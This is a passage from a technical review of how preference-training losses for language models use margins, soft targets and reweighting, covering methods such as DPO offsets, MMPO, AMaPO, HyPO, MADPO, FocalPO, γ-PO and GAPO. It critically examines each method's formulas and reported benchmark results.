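Adding the margin also shifted reward scores towards two extremes in histograms of the test set, and the large margins shifted them more. The loss plausibly causes this because a reward model gives each response a single score, and one way to separate many clear pairs by 3 points is to score good responses in a high group and bad ones in a low group. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution, and they recommend further work on calibration.

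### Llama 3 and an outside test

Meta removed the margin from the reward-model loss for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This refers to the amount of preference data, so it doesn't show whether the margin would help a larger model trained on the same data.

There are at least two possible explanations. First, under Bradley-Terry, ordinary choices already reflect the strength of a preference, because annotators choose the same side more consistently when the difference is large. A reward model can learn this from many similar pairs, so explicit ratings should help most when data are scarce. Second, the mix of ratings may have changed. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" ratings grew as the chat models improved. These pairs have a target margin of zero, so a margin based on ratings can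 do little when most pairs are close.

The two reports are good evidence that Meta used the loss on more than a million comparisons and later decided it wasn't worth keeping. They are weaker evidence about when the loss helps, because the published ablation covers one reward model on Meta's internal annotations, so outsiders can't repeat it on the same data.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, ran a similar experiment on public data. They had GPT-4 rate pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a four-level scale close to Meta's, then trained reward models with and without the resulting margins. Accuracy rose from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs that GPT-4 had annotated, and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the ordinary test set. The second gain is better evidence, because GPT-4 supplied the margins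 and its annotations could have inflated the gain on the first test. The second gain is somewhat larger than Meta's average gain, but the baseline was weak, since Qin and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 71.68% on the same test without any margin.

Replacing the ratings with the model's own average margin in each batch raised average accuracy over six datasets by 2.1 points for a 410-million-parameter model but only 0.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter one.

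### Estimating strength with ten reward models

Many preference datasets contain only choices, without strength ratings. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated strength from the choices themselves. They trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data, changing only the order of the training pairs, and took each pair's average margin across the ten models as its strength.

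In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address, and the pair had a preference strength of 9.16. Another pair, whose responses were nearly interchangeable follow-up questions about planning a running routine, had a strength of 0.003. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected response even after training on the label.

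Negative strength was a good sign of a wrong label, at least according to GPT-4. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Meta's ratings, by contrast, never fall below zero and rest on the assumption that the annotator chose the right side.

The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. The other tenths worked much better, though the strongest did not produce the best model. On that tenth, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose, and the researchers concluded that the model was learning superficial patterns.

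Adding the estimated strength as a margin brought only a minor improvement on the strongest tenth. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the already large differences between the responses. Soft labels (label smoothing with an assumed error rate α) helped more, and combining them with the margin worked particularly well. One can see why by finding the lead at which the combined loss is lowest, assuming that the margin shifts both terms in the same way:

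z = m + log((1 − α)/α).

For α = 0.1, the stopping point is 2.2 above the target. Soft labels alone give every pair the same stopping point, and the margin alone gives none. Using both lets strong pairs reach a wide lead without rewarding unlimited growth in that lead.

On the full dataset, the adaptive margin improved the reward model, but it didn't solve the problem of wrong labels. Consider a pair with a strength of −5.86, like the one Wang and colleagues present as an example of an incorrect preference. If they subtract this margin inside the logistic function, the pair starts with a weight of 0.003 instead of 0.50, so the model barely learns from it at first. As the other data teach the model to rank the pair against its label, however, z falls. At z = −5.86 the weight is back at 0.50. Without the margin it would be 0.997, so the wrong label still has about half its usual influence.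 (The printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on the gradient. This is presumably a misprint.)

In the full training runs, reward models trained with the plain loss and with the margin were both most accurate on the original validation set after about 4,500 steps, then got worse. Their accuracy also fluctuated on two other sets, one labelled by GPT-4 and one limited to pairs on which GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. Models trained with the suspect labels flipped or softened were steadier on all three sets. The researchers also used the reward models for reinforcement learning without a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The KL divergence rose sharply late in training with the plain and margin versions, but grew steadily with the versions trained on corrected labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that an adaptive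 margin "almost always benefits" reward modelling, but their results suggest that the labels should be corrected first.

### Offsets and soft targets in DPO

The same idea works without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, a reward model both labels the pairs and supplies the margins in this method, so a pair that it badly misjudges could get both a wrong label and a large margin. In the method of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, people supply the labels, so the reward models can score the rejected response above the chosen one, which makes the margin negative.

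In DPO, the size of an offset also depends on β. With β = 0.1, a target of 3 corresponds to a lead of 30 units of log-probability, or multiplying the odds of the chosen response by about 10 trillion. Many pairs will never reach that lead. If z stays between 0 and 0.5, a pair with m = 3 keeps a weight above 0.9, while the weight of a pair with m = 0 never exceeds 0.5. In such a run, the offset acts almost like a fixed weight on each pair rather than a target.

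Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), use the rating gap to change the label instead. For a rating gap g, they set the probability that the chosen response should win to p = σ(γg), where γ controls how quickly the probability rises with the gap. The loss is then

L = −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z).

Under the soft target, a pair's weight is p − σ(z), which is zero at z = γg and negative above it. In the paper's example, two acrostic poems rated 10 and 1 get a target probability of 0.95, while two rated 10 and 7 get about 0.7. The next table compares the weights of similar pairs under an additive margin and a soft target, with γg = m = 3 for the wide gap and 1 for the narrow gap.

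| z | Plain DPO | Additive margin, wide gap | Additive margin, narrow gap | Soft target, wide gap | Soft target, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.26 |

At the start of training, the soft target gives the wide-gap pair twice the weight of the narrow-gap pair, a larger ratio than the additive margin produces. Later, it shrinks the preferred response's lead if that lead exceeds what the rating implies, as IPO does, but with a separate target for each pair.

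Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on two datasets. UltraFeedback has ratings from GPT-4, while SHP consists of Reddit replies with scores based on users' votes. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
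| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on SHP are substantial. Preference training without MMPO made the 7B model worse, but training with MMPO improved it. The gains on UltraFeedback are much less certain. When the researchers removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with no rating gap and trained with DPO again, the score fell from 7.40 to 6.93, yet it was 7.07 after they removed 65% of the pairs. Removing a few tied pairs is unlikely to do more damage than removing most of the dataset, so scores probably vary by several tenths from run to run. If so, MMPO's 0.13-point advantage could be chance.

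The same filtering on SHP, which kept only the 57% of pairs with score differences above 5, raised DPO from 6.49 to 7.08. Most of MMPO's advantage there may therefore come from reducing the influence of pairs with small score differences, and less of it from the exact targets.

The claim that MMPO keeps margins under control has better support. In the third pass through UltraFeedback, DPO's margins on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, whereas MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score improved. On a group of existing preference test sets, MMPO's expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.097, compared with 0.198 for DPO. A loss with realistic target probabilities should improve calibration in this way. Softening the labels of all UltraFeedback pairs equally lowered DPO's MT-Bench score to 7.12.

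### Comparing one preference with another

Ratings are often inconsistent between annotators, so the researchers behind *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* ask a simpler question. An annotator sees two preference pairs and decides which shows the stronger preference. The loss then uses the current model margin of the weaker pair, z_w, as the target for the stronger pair:

−log σ(z_s − z_w).

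Training treats z_w as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The first version of the loss was unstable because the targets could grow without limit, so the researchers restricted them to between 0 and 10 and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

The experiments used two ways of choosing comparisons. In equal sampling, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. In random sampling, two pairs are drawn at random and the stronger is labeled. A pair at the 90th percentile of strength then wins about 90% of its comparisons, and a pair at the 10th percentile wins about 10%. Only the stronger pair in a comparison contributes a gradient, so the first gets about nine times as many updates as the second. Random sampling therefore combines an additive margin with extra weight on pairs with strong preferences.

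The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback, with six random seeds. Test accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the model ranks correctly. UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, scored each model's answers against those from plain DPO.

| Margin in DPO | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
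| None | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rating gap | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by rating gap | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Inferred, equal sampling | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Inferred, random sampling | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The rated margin clearly beat the fixed one on UltraRM scores, which suggests that the differences between the targets matter more than having a target. Multiplying the loss by the gap gave similar accuracy but worse answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had found multiplication better than an additive margin for reward models, so the better choice may depend on what one is training.

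Random sampling produced the best answers, but this experiment can't show that comparisons are better annotations than ratings. The researchers generated the comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings, so the inferred margins used less information than the rated ones. Any advantage must come from how the method trains on that information, including the extra updates on clear pairs. The advantage over rated margins was also only 1.1 points on UltraRM's win rate, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 points on each figure.

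The inferred-margin runs also made more updates, because they used two comparisons for every original pair and so had twice as many training examples. To control for this, the researchers trained the other versions for two passes through the full dataset. The best of them reached a win rate of 59.5%, still below the 62.4% reached with inferred margins, so extra training doesn't explain the whole result.

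On a subset of 7,500 pairs, however, the number of comparisons made a large difference. Random sampling won 57% of the time with one comparison per pair, 71% with two and 77% with four, while rated margins won 60%. The reported 17-point advantage in this setting is therefore for random sampling with four times as many training examples as the baseline, which was trained for a single pass.

A more realistic test used 5,000 preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini make the comparisons directly. Random sampling had a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for rated margins. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for rated margins and 7.7% for plain DPO. Rated margins alone gave most of the gain over plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and the difference between the two kinds of margin was within the uncertainty.

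A noise test raises further doubts about how much the comparison labels contribute. The researchers flipped labels at random, more often when two preferences were close in strength. In the noisiest setting, with ratings from 1 to 10, even the clearest possible comparison would keep its correct label only 64% of the time. Random sampling still won 59% of its comparisons with plain DPO, compared with 56% in the least noisy setting. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the labels had little influence on the result. However, win rates fell when they flipped labels at the same rate regardless of strength, so the evidence is mixed.

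### Accuracy on weak preferences and the quality of answers

The two sampling methods show that higher accuracy on preference pairs doesn't guarantee better answers. Equal sampling raised test accuracy by almost 9 points over plain DPO by ranking more weak preferences correctly, but it did worse on strong ones. On RewardBench, it scored 87.7% on chat and 69.8% on reasoning, while random sampling scored 82.7% and 76.4%. The same pattern appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters, where equal sampling had higher test accuracy than random sampling (82% to 71%) but a lower win rate against plain DPO (56% to 63%).

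The researchers suggest that equal sampling leads the model to overfit noisy labels on weak preferences. They support this with a bound on test error for linear reward models, which grows with the square root of Σ 1/mᵢ², where mᵢ is the margin of training pair i. A pair with a margin of 0.5 adds 4 to this sum, while a pair with a margin of 3 adds only 0.11, so many weak preferences can make the bound much higher. The bound offers some intuition, but language models are not linear, and a higher bound doesn't mean the actual error is higher.

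The results fit the view of Touvron and colleagues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most. Ordinary test accuracy counts a nearly tied pair as much as a pair with one excellent and one useless answer, so it can rise through gains on many close pairs even when accuracy falls on the clearly different ones. Equal sampling produced worse answers than random sampling, but the trade-off was not severe, since UltraRM still scored the equal-sampling answers higher than those of plain DPO 57.8% of the time.

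## Experiments that reweight pairs by the model's own errors

Most margins in the previous experiments depended on how strongly people or a judge preferred one response. Other methods change a pair's target or weight according to how well a model currently ranks the pair. They start from evidence that preference training corrects few misranked pairs, a finding reported in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).

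The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, and the model reached 55.9% ranking accuracy on evaluation pairs, where chance is 50%. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, tested a similar model on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. The model ranked 91.6% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 15.0% when the better response had the worse style.

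Low ranking accuracy doesn't always mean training has failed, because a DPO pair can pass its target while the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one. A long chosen response may also stay less likely than a short rejected one simply because it has more tokens.

### SimPO's fixed target

SimPO, the usual baseline for these methods, avoids both problems by dropping the reference model and averaging over tokens:

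z = β ( log π(y_c | x)/|y_c| − log π(y_r | x)/|y_r| ), with the loss −log σ(z − m).

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and m is the same for every pair. The required lead per token is m/β. Deng and colleagues searched over β values of 2 and 2.5 and six values of m between 0.3 and 1.6. The smallest resulting lead requires the chosen response's tokens to be on average 1.13 times as likely as the rejected one's, and the largest requires them to be 2.2 times as likely.

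The average log-probability can also rank a pair differently from the total. If a chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and a rejected one has 40 tokens with an average of −1.5, SimPO counts the pair as correctly ranked. The totals are −100 and −60, so the model is far more likely to produce the rejected response. Deng and colleagues treat the two rankings as equivalent, which is true only for responses of equal length. Yuan and colleagues also found that a model trained with SimPO still gave the rejected response a higher total probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs, probably in part because of this difference.

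A constant target mostly raises the weights of pairs the model already ranks correctly, as the derivation of the weights showed. The newer methods are designed to direct that extra weight to particular pairs, but the choice of pairs differs between methods.

### AMaPO: a target for pairs below the batch average

Deng and colleagues argue that SimPO wastes updates on correctly ranked pairs and that DPO gives misranked pairs too little weight. AMaPO replaces SimPO's constant with a target computed from the current batch. If μ is the average model margin in the batch and s its standard deviation, the method first calculates

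a = max( μ(μ − z)/s, 0 ).

The target is zero if a is zero, and βeᵃ otherwise. Training treats it as a constant at each step, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the target.

The target jumps at the batch average margin, even though the formula looks gradual. Once a is above zero, the target is at least β, and Deng and colleagues got their best results with β around 3. A pair just below the average therefore has a target of about 3, while a pair just above it has none. If the average is 1, the first pair has a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.27, although their margins are almost the same. Because the dividing line is the batch average rather than zero, AMaPO also raises the weights of some correctly ranked pairs. If a batch had a negative average, the printed formula would give targets to the pairs above the average, the reverse of what its designers intended.

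Applied to the four margins from the earlier worked example, AMaPO with β = 3 gives weights of 1.00, 0.97, 0.29 and 0.05.

| Loss | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 0.9 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.88 (51%) | 0.50 (29%) | 0.29 (17%) | 0.05 (3%) |
| SimPO, m = 1 | 0.95 (41%) | 0.73 (31%) | 0.52 (23%) | 0.12 (5%) |
| AMaPO, β = 3 | 1.00 (43%) | 0.97 (42%) | 0.29 (13%) | 0.05 (2%) |

These weights resemble those of a hinge loss whose target is the batch average, with a logistic tail above that average. AMaPO gives the misranked pair a smaller share of the total weight than the plain logistic loss does, because no additive margin can raise a weight above 1. Most of the extra weight goes to the pair at zero.

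On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO had higher length-controlled win rates than SimPO in all four settings. With a Llama-3-8B model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 26.4% for AMaPO and 22.0% for SimPO. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the gap was smaller, with 46.1% for AMaPO and 44.7% for SimPO.

The evidence that AMaPO corrects more misranked pairs is weaker. On prompts and response models seen in training, it ranked 77.3% of pairs correctly with the fine-tuned Llama model, compared with 78.1% for SimPO and 64.7% for DPO. It was also slightly behind SimPO on the other Llama model, but about 1 point ahead on the two Mistral models. On the RM-Bench pairs where the better response has the worse style, it ranked 25.4% correctly with the fine-tuned Llama model and SimPO ranked 23.3%, both worse than guessing.

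An ablation also casts doubt on the explanation. Deng and colleagues removed the rule that sets the target to zero for well-ranked pairs (those above the average). On the fine-tuned Llama model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%, as they expected. On the instruction-tuned model, it rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. The rule therefore seems to help the fine-tuned model and hurt the instruction-tuned one, at least on AlpacaEval 2.

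### HyPO: no negative reference targets

Yuan and colleagues keep the reference model but ignore it when it favours the rejected response. With d_θ and d_ref again standing for the log-probability gaps in the trained and reference models, HyPO's loss is

−log σ( β(d_θ − max(0, d_ref)) ).

The clipped term equals one of the margins proposed by Yang and colleagues if the smallest acceptable gap is set to zero. Both are meant to stop DPO's weight on misranked pairs from fading too early, a problem Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. If the reference model already favours the chosen response, HyPO and DPO give the pair the same weight.

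The clipping changes a pair's starting weight more when β is larger. A pair with d_ref = −30 starts with a HyPO weight of 0.95 at β = 0.1 and 0.57 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.50 under DPO in both cases. Yuan and colleagues included both values in their search.

The cleanest comparison used the same starting model, data and settings for HyPO and DPO. HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, which still left about four in ten evaluation pairs misranked. The judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons.

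In the main experiments, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 34.7% with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, compared with 24.3% for DPO and 30.7% for SimPO. Besides clipping, this version used a reference model already trained with SimPO and an extra constant margin of 10 units of log-probability. Averaged over the two Llama models and both AlpacaEval win rates, full HyPO led DPO by 8.9 points. With clipping alone, it led by 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the improvement. The clipping-only version averaged 36.8%, about the same as SimPO's 36.5%.

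### MADPO: weights from a separate reward model

The method in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, MADPO, looks at the errors of a reward model instead of those of the language model. It first trains the reward model on the preference data. If h is the reward model's margin for a pair, the DPO loss is then multiplied by

w = σ(ch)/σ(h) for h above −τ, and w = 1 otherwise.

The coefficient c is largest for margins near zero, falls to 1 at |h| = τ and keeps falling towards a minimum below 1. The stated aim is to amplify pairs with small margins and damp those with large ones. With a maximum c of 4, a minimum of 0, τ = 7 and a moderately sharp transition (λ = 1 in the formula for c), c takes these values:

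| Reward model's margin h | −8 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier w | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.66 |

The amplification is modest, since the multiplier never exceeds about 1.4 with these settings. The effect is much larger when the reward model mildly or moderately disagrees with the label, and a pair at h = −2 has almost no influence on training. MADPO therefore also filters out pairs with suspicious labels, although it is presented as a method for learning more from difficult pairs.

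The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair of outputs in both orders, and a summary won only if it was chosen both times. Against the untrained model, DPO's wins exceeded its losses by 42 to 45 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. In the ablation, a version of MADPO that reweighted only pairs with a margin |h| below τ reached 80 to 83 points, while a version that reweighted only pairs with larger margins reached 48 to 52.

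The paper attributes the large gain to amplifying informative pairs. But the first version also cuts the weights of pairs with negative margins above −τ, so discarding doubtful labels could explain the result just as well. To separate the two effects, one could keep the weights at 1 for all negative h and leave the amplification of positive margins unchanged.

Full MADPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 points. It beat β-DPO, which raises β for batches with larger model margins, by 2 to 11 points. All the results come from one model family and one summarisation task, which the paper lists as a limitation.

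### FocalPO and γ-PO: less emphasis on misranked pairs

FocalPO (2025) takes the opposite approach to HyPO and AMaPO, lowering the weights of misranked pairs so that the model learns mainly from pairs it already ranks correctly. In the form given by Deng and colleagues, with p = σ(z) as in DPO, its loss and weight are

loss = −pᵏ log p

w(z) = pᵏ(1 − p)(1 + k log p).

Setting k = 0 gives DPO. With k = 0.1, the four pairs of the worked example have weights of 0.56, 0.43, 0.27 and 0.05. Compared with DPO, the weight of the misranked pair, at −2, falls by more than a third, while the weight of the pair at 3 barely changes. The misranked pair still has 43% of the total weight, the same share as under AMaPO, even though the two methods have opposite aims.

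A larger k can reverse the update. When p is below e^(−1/k), the factor 1 + k log p is negative, and training pushes the pair further in the wrong direction. This happens below z = −0.54 for k = 1, but only below about z = −10 for k = 0.1.

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, FocalPO had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO with all four models, but lower ones than SimPO. It scored 27.2% against DPO's 24.3% on the fine-tuned Llama model and 45.1% against 40.9% on the instruction-tuned one.

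Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also want to give uncertain pairs less influence. One of their example pairs, about relieving work stress, compares outdoor sports with stretching during breaks. Another compares talking to friends and family with drinking more alcohol. Their method, γ-PO, should set a higher target margin for the second pair, which is clearer. But it measures confidence by the model's own margin, so a pair that looks clear to a person will get a lower target if the model misranks it.

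The targets come from a small optimisation problem. Within a group of pairs, γ-PO chooses targets that average m₀ and make the logistic loss as low as possible, with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from equal targets. Lowering a pair's target by a small amount reduces the loss in proportion to σ(m − z), which is largest for misranked pairs. The method therefore takes some of the target from pairs with small or negative margins and gives it to pairs with large ones. Solving the problem gives

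mᵢ ∝ exp( −(m₀/τ) σ(mᵢ − zᵢ) ).

Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest target is at most exp(m₀/τ) times the smallest. The reported settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were m₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which make this factor 1.04. Adjusting targets by so little changes no pair's weight by more than about 0.004, so by the formula as printed, γ-PO with these settings is almost identical to SimPO. If the 0.4 is instead a target per unit of β, the actual average target would be 4 and the factor would be about 1.5, enough to have a noticeable effect.

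Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 54.3% to 55.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 33.3% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model improved from 31.5% to 37.3%. Gains this large are hard to attribute to a change of 0.004 in the weights, so either the implementation uses larger targets than the paper reports or something else differed between the runs.

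### One misranked pair under HyPO and FocalPO

Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and a reference gap of −3. After some training, the model's gap has improved to −1, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. The table shows this pair at gaps from −5, where other updates have made the error worse than at the start, to 0, where both responses are equally likely.

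| Model's gap d_θ | DPO | HyPO | FocalPO, k = 0.1 | FocalPO, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.56 | −0.12 |
| −3 (start) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At a gap of −1, HyPO gives the pair six times the weight that DPO or FocalPO with k = 0.1 does. HyPO treats the pair as an error because the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. FocalPO uses DPO's score, which is z = 2 here, so it treats the pair as correctly ranked.

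The methods differ most clearly at a gap of −5, which both definitions count as an error. HyPO applies nearly the maximum weight there, while FocalPO with k = 1 would widen the rejected response's lead. HyPO's update is clearly better if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, FocalPO limits the damage, and with k = 1 its update favors the better response.

### When the label is wrong

The main objection to emphasising misranked pairs is that the model's ranking may be correct and the label wrong. Suppose the model favours the truly better response by u, but the label favours the other. The pair's margin is then −u, and its logistic weight is σ(u). This weight rises as the model becomes more confident, from 0.88 at u = 2 to 0.95 at 3 and 0.99 at 5. With a correct label, the same pair would have weights of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.01. The mislabelled pair loses weight only if the model learns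 the wrong preference. If 5% of labels are wrong, the wrong and correct labels have equal total weights at u = 2.9, which is where margins stop growing in Xu and colleagues' equation for DPO.

AMaPO raises the weight of a mislabelled pair at z = −3 only slightly, from 0.95 to almost exactly 1, while FocalPO with k = 0.1 lowers it to 0.49. HyPO's effect is largest at the start of training, when a mislabelled pair that the reference model ranks correctly can have a weight of 0.95 instead of DPO's 0.50. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise in this situation.

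MADPO's behaviour depends on the reward model. It almost removes a wrongly labelled pair with h = −2, but gives one with h = −8 the full DPO weight. The cut-off at −τ stops the multiplier from growing exponentially as h becomes more negative. To test the cut-off, the paper inverted the labels of confidently ranked pairs until they made up 30% of the training data, then turned off gradient clipping. Without the cut-off, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude, while full MADPO's stayed close to DPO's. This shows that training remains stable under extreme noise, but the test measured only gradient sizes, so it isn't evidence that the resulting model writes better summaries.

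### Label smoothing and γ-PO under random noise

The simplest remedy for wrong labels is label smoothing. With an assumed error rate ε, a pair's weight becomes

w(z) = σ(−z) − ε.

Smoothing subtracts the same amount, ε, from every pair's weight. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a pair at z = −2 falls from 0.88 to 0.78, and the weight of a pair at z = 3 falls from 0.05 to −0.05. Smoothing helps because it limits every pair's margin. It doesn't identify wrong labels or reduce their influence relative to correct ones at a given point in training.

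Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO performs a kind of label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Their proof equates the values of the two losses, but updates depend on the gradients, which can still differ. Raising a pair's target margin increases its weight in the update, whereas label smoothing decreases it.

To test robustness, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with 10% or 20% of the labels randomly reversed. The table gives the average of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate. The third method, β-SimPO, adjusts β using the model's margins.

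| Loss | Original labels | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9% | 24.9% | 23.1% | 3.8 points |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 27.1% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 3.0 points |
| β-SimPO | 27.7% | 25.5% | 24.4% | 3.3 points |
| γ-PO with SimPO | 29.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% | 4.3 points |

γ-PO had the highest average on the original labels and at both noise levels, but its average fell more than any other method's as noise increased. Sun and colleagues conclude that it handles noise best because it led at both noise levels, which doesn't account for its lead on the original labels. Its lead over SimPO shrank from 2.1 points to 1.6 as noise increased. If γ-PO worked by limiting the influence of wrong labels, that lead should have grown.

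Label smoothing had the smallest fall, but the falls differ by about as much as the uncertainty of a single evaluation, which is about 1.4 points for an AlpacaEval win rate. Smoothing also accounts for much of what γ-PO gained elsewhere. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SimPO with smoothing had a length-controlled win rate of 38.8%, and γ-PO had 39.0%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, smoothing raised the Arena-Hard result to 36.5%, close to γ-PO's 37.3%, but lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.3 points.

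### GAPO: weighting by stability

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, try to separate useful hard pairs from wrong labels by testing how stable each margin is. Their method, GAPO, works in three steps. It calculates the average margin in a batch, using SimPO's score without β. It then makes a temporary copy of the model and moves its parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers this average fastest. Finally, it measures how much each pair's margin falls in the changed copy. If the fall is Γ, the pair's weight is

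w = βσ(γ − βΓ),

where γ is a constant shared by all pairs. A pair whose margin collapses gets a smaller weight. The size of the current margin doesn't enter the formula, so a misranked pair can keep a large weight if its margin is stable.

Cho and colleagues report that the pairs with the smallest weights contain more wrong labels than the rest, but it is not obvious why. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin in both the original model and the copy, so it also changes the sign of Γ if the copy stays the same. Pairs with correct labels should mostly agree with the batch's average direction and have positive Γ. Pairs with reversed labels should then tend to have negative Γ, and GAPO would give them larger weights, not smaller ones. One possible reason for the reported result is that each pair also contributes to the batch average. If the gradients of different pairs have little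 in common, a pair's own contribution dominates, and Γ mainly measures how large its gradient is.

The noise tests support GAPO, whatever its mechanism. Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In one test they reversed labels at random, and in the other they reversed them according to length, which taught the model that shorter answers were better. GAPO ranked more test pairs correctly than the other methods at every noise level. In the length-based test, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, fell below plain DPO once 20% of the labels were reversed.

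The structured test is more realistic than the random one, since annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern. It is also harder for methods that rely on the model's disagreement with the label. When many wrong labels share the same bias, the model can learn that bias and rank those pairs as labeled. Their logistic weights then fall only because the model has already learned the wrong labels.

GAPO's advantage was smaller when the test measured the quality of answers. On Mistral-7B-Instruct with 20% of labels reversed at random, GAPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.8%, compared with 25.1% for SimPO and 27.4% for Dr. DPO. In the main results, which used the original labels, GAPO had 35.7% and SimPO had 32.1%. As with γ-PO, the lead over SimPO was somewhat smaller with noisy labels, so GAPO seems to improve training in general more than it protects against random noise.

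### Why opposed methods all report gains

HyPO increases the weights of misranked pairs and FocalPO decreases them, yet both beat DPO in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over the two Llama models and both AlpacaEval win rates, FocalPO scored 3.2 points higher than DPO, and HyPO's clipping alone scored 4.7 points higher. These results suggest that the direction of the reweighting isn't decisive, since otherwise one of these changes should have made the model worse.

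A partial explanation is that the methods are less opposed than their descriptions suggest. To identify errors, HyPO uses the total probabilities of the responses, AMaPO the average per token, FocalPO the gain over the reference model, and MADPO a separate reward model, so a pair can be an error under one definition and correct under another. The weights may also change less than the methods' names imply, as with FocalPO at small k and γ-PO at its reported settings.

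Tuning is another likely reason. A new method usually adds at least one setting, and each setting gives its developers another chance to find a good run. MADPO adds four, and its paper tuned them one after another instead of testing every combination. The baselines may have had less favourable searches. MADPO beat IPO by about 65 points on Reddit summaries, but Tang and colleagues found that squared and logistic losses performed about equally well on the same task when each had its best β. In their experiment with human labels, the best values lay between 0.1 and 1, whereas the search in *Margin Adaptive DPO* stopped at 0.1. IPO's poor result may therefore come from an unsuitable β.

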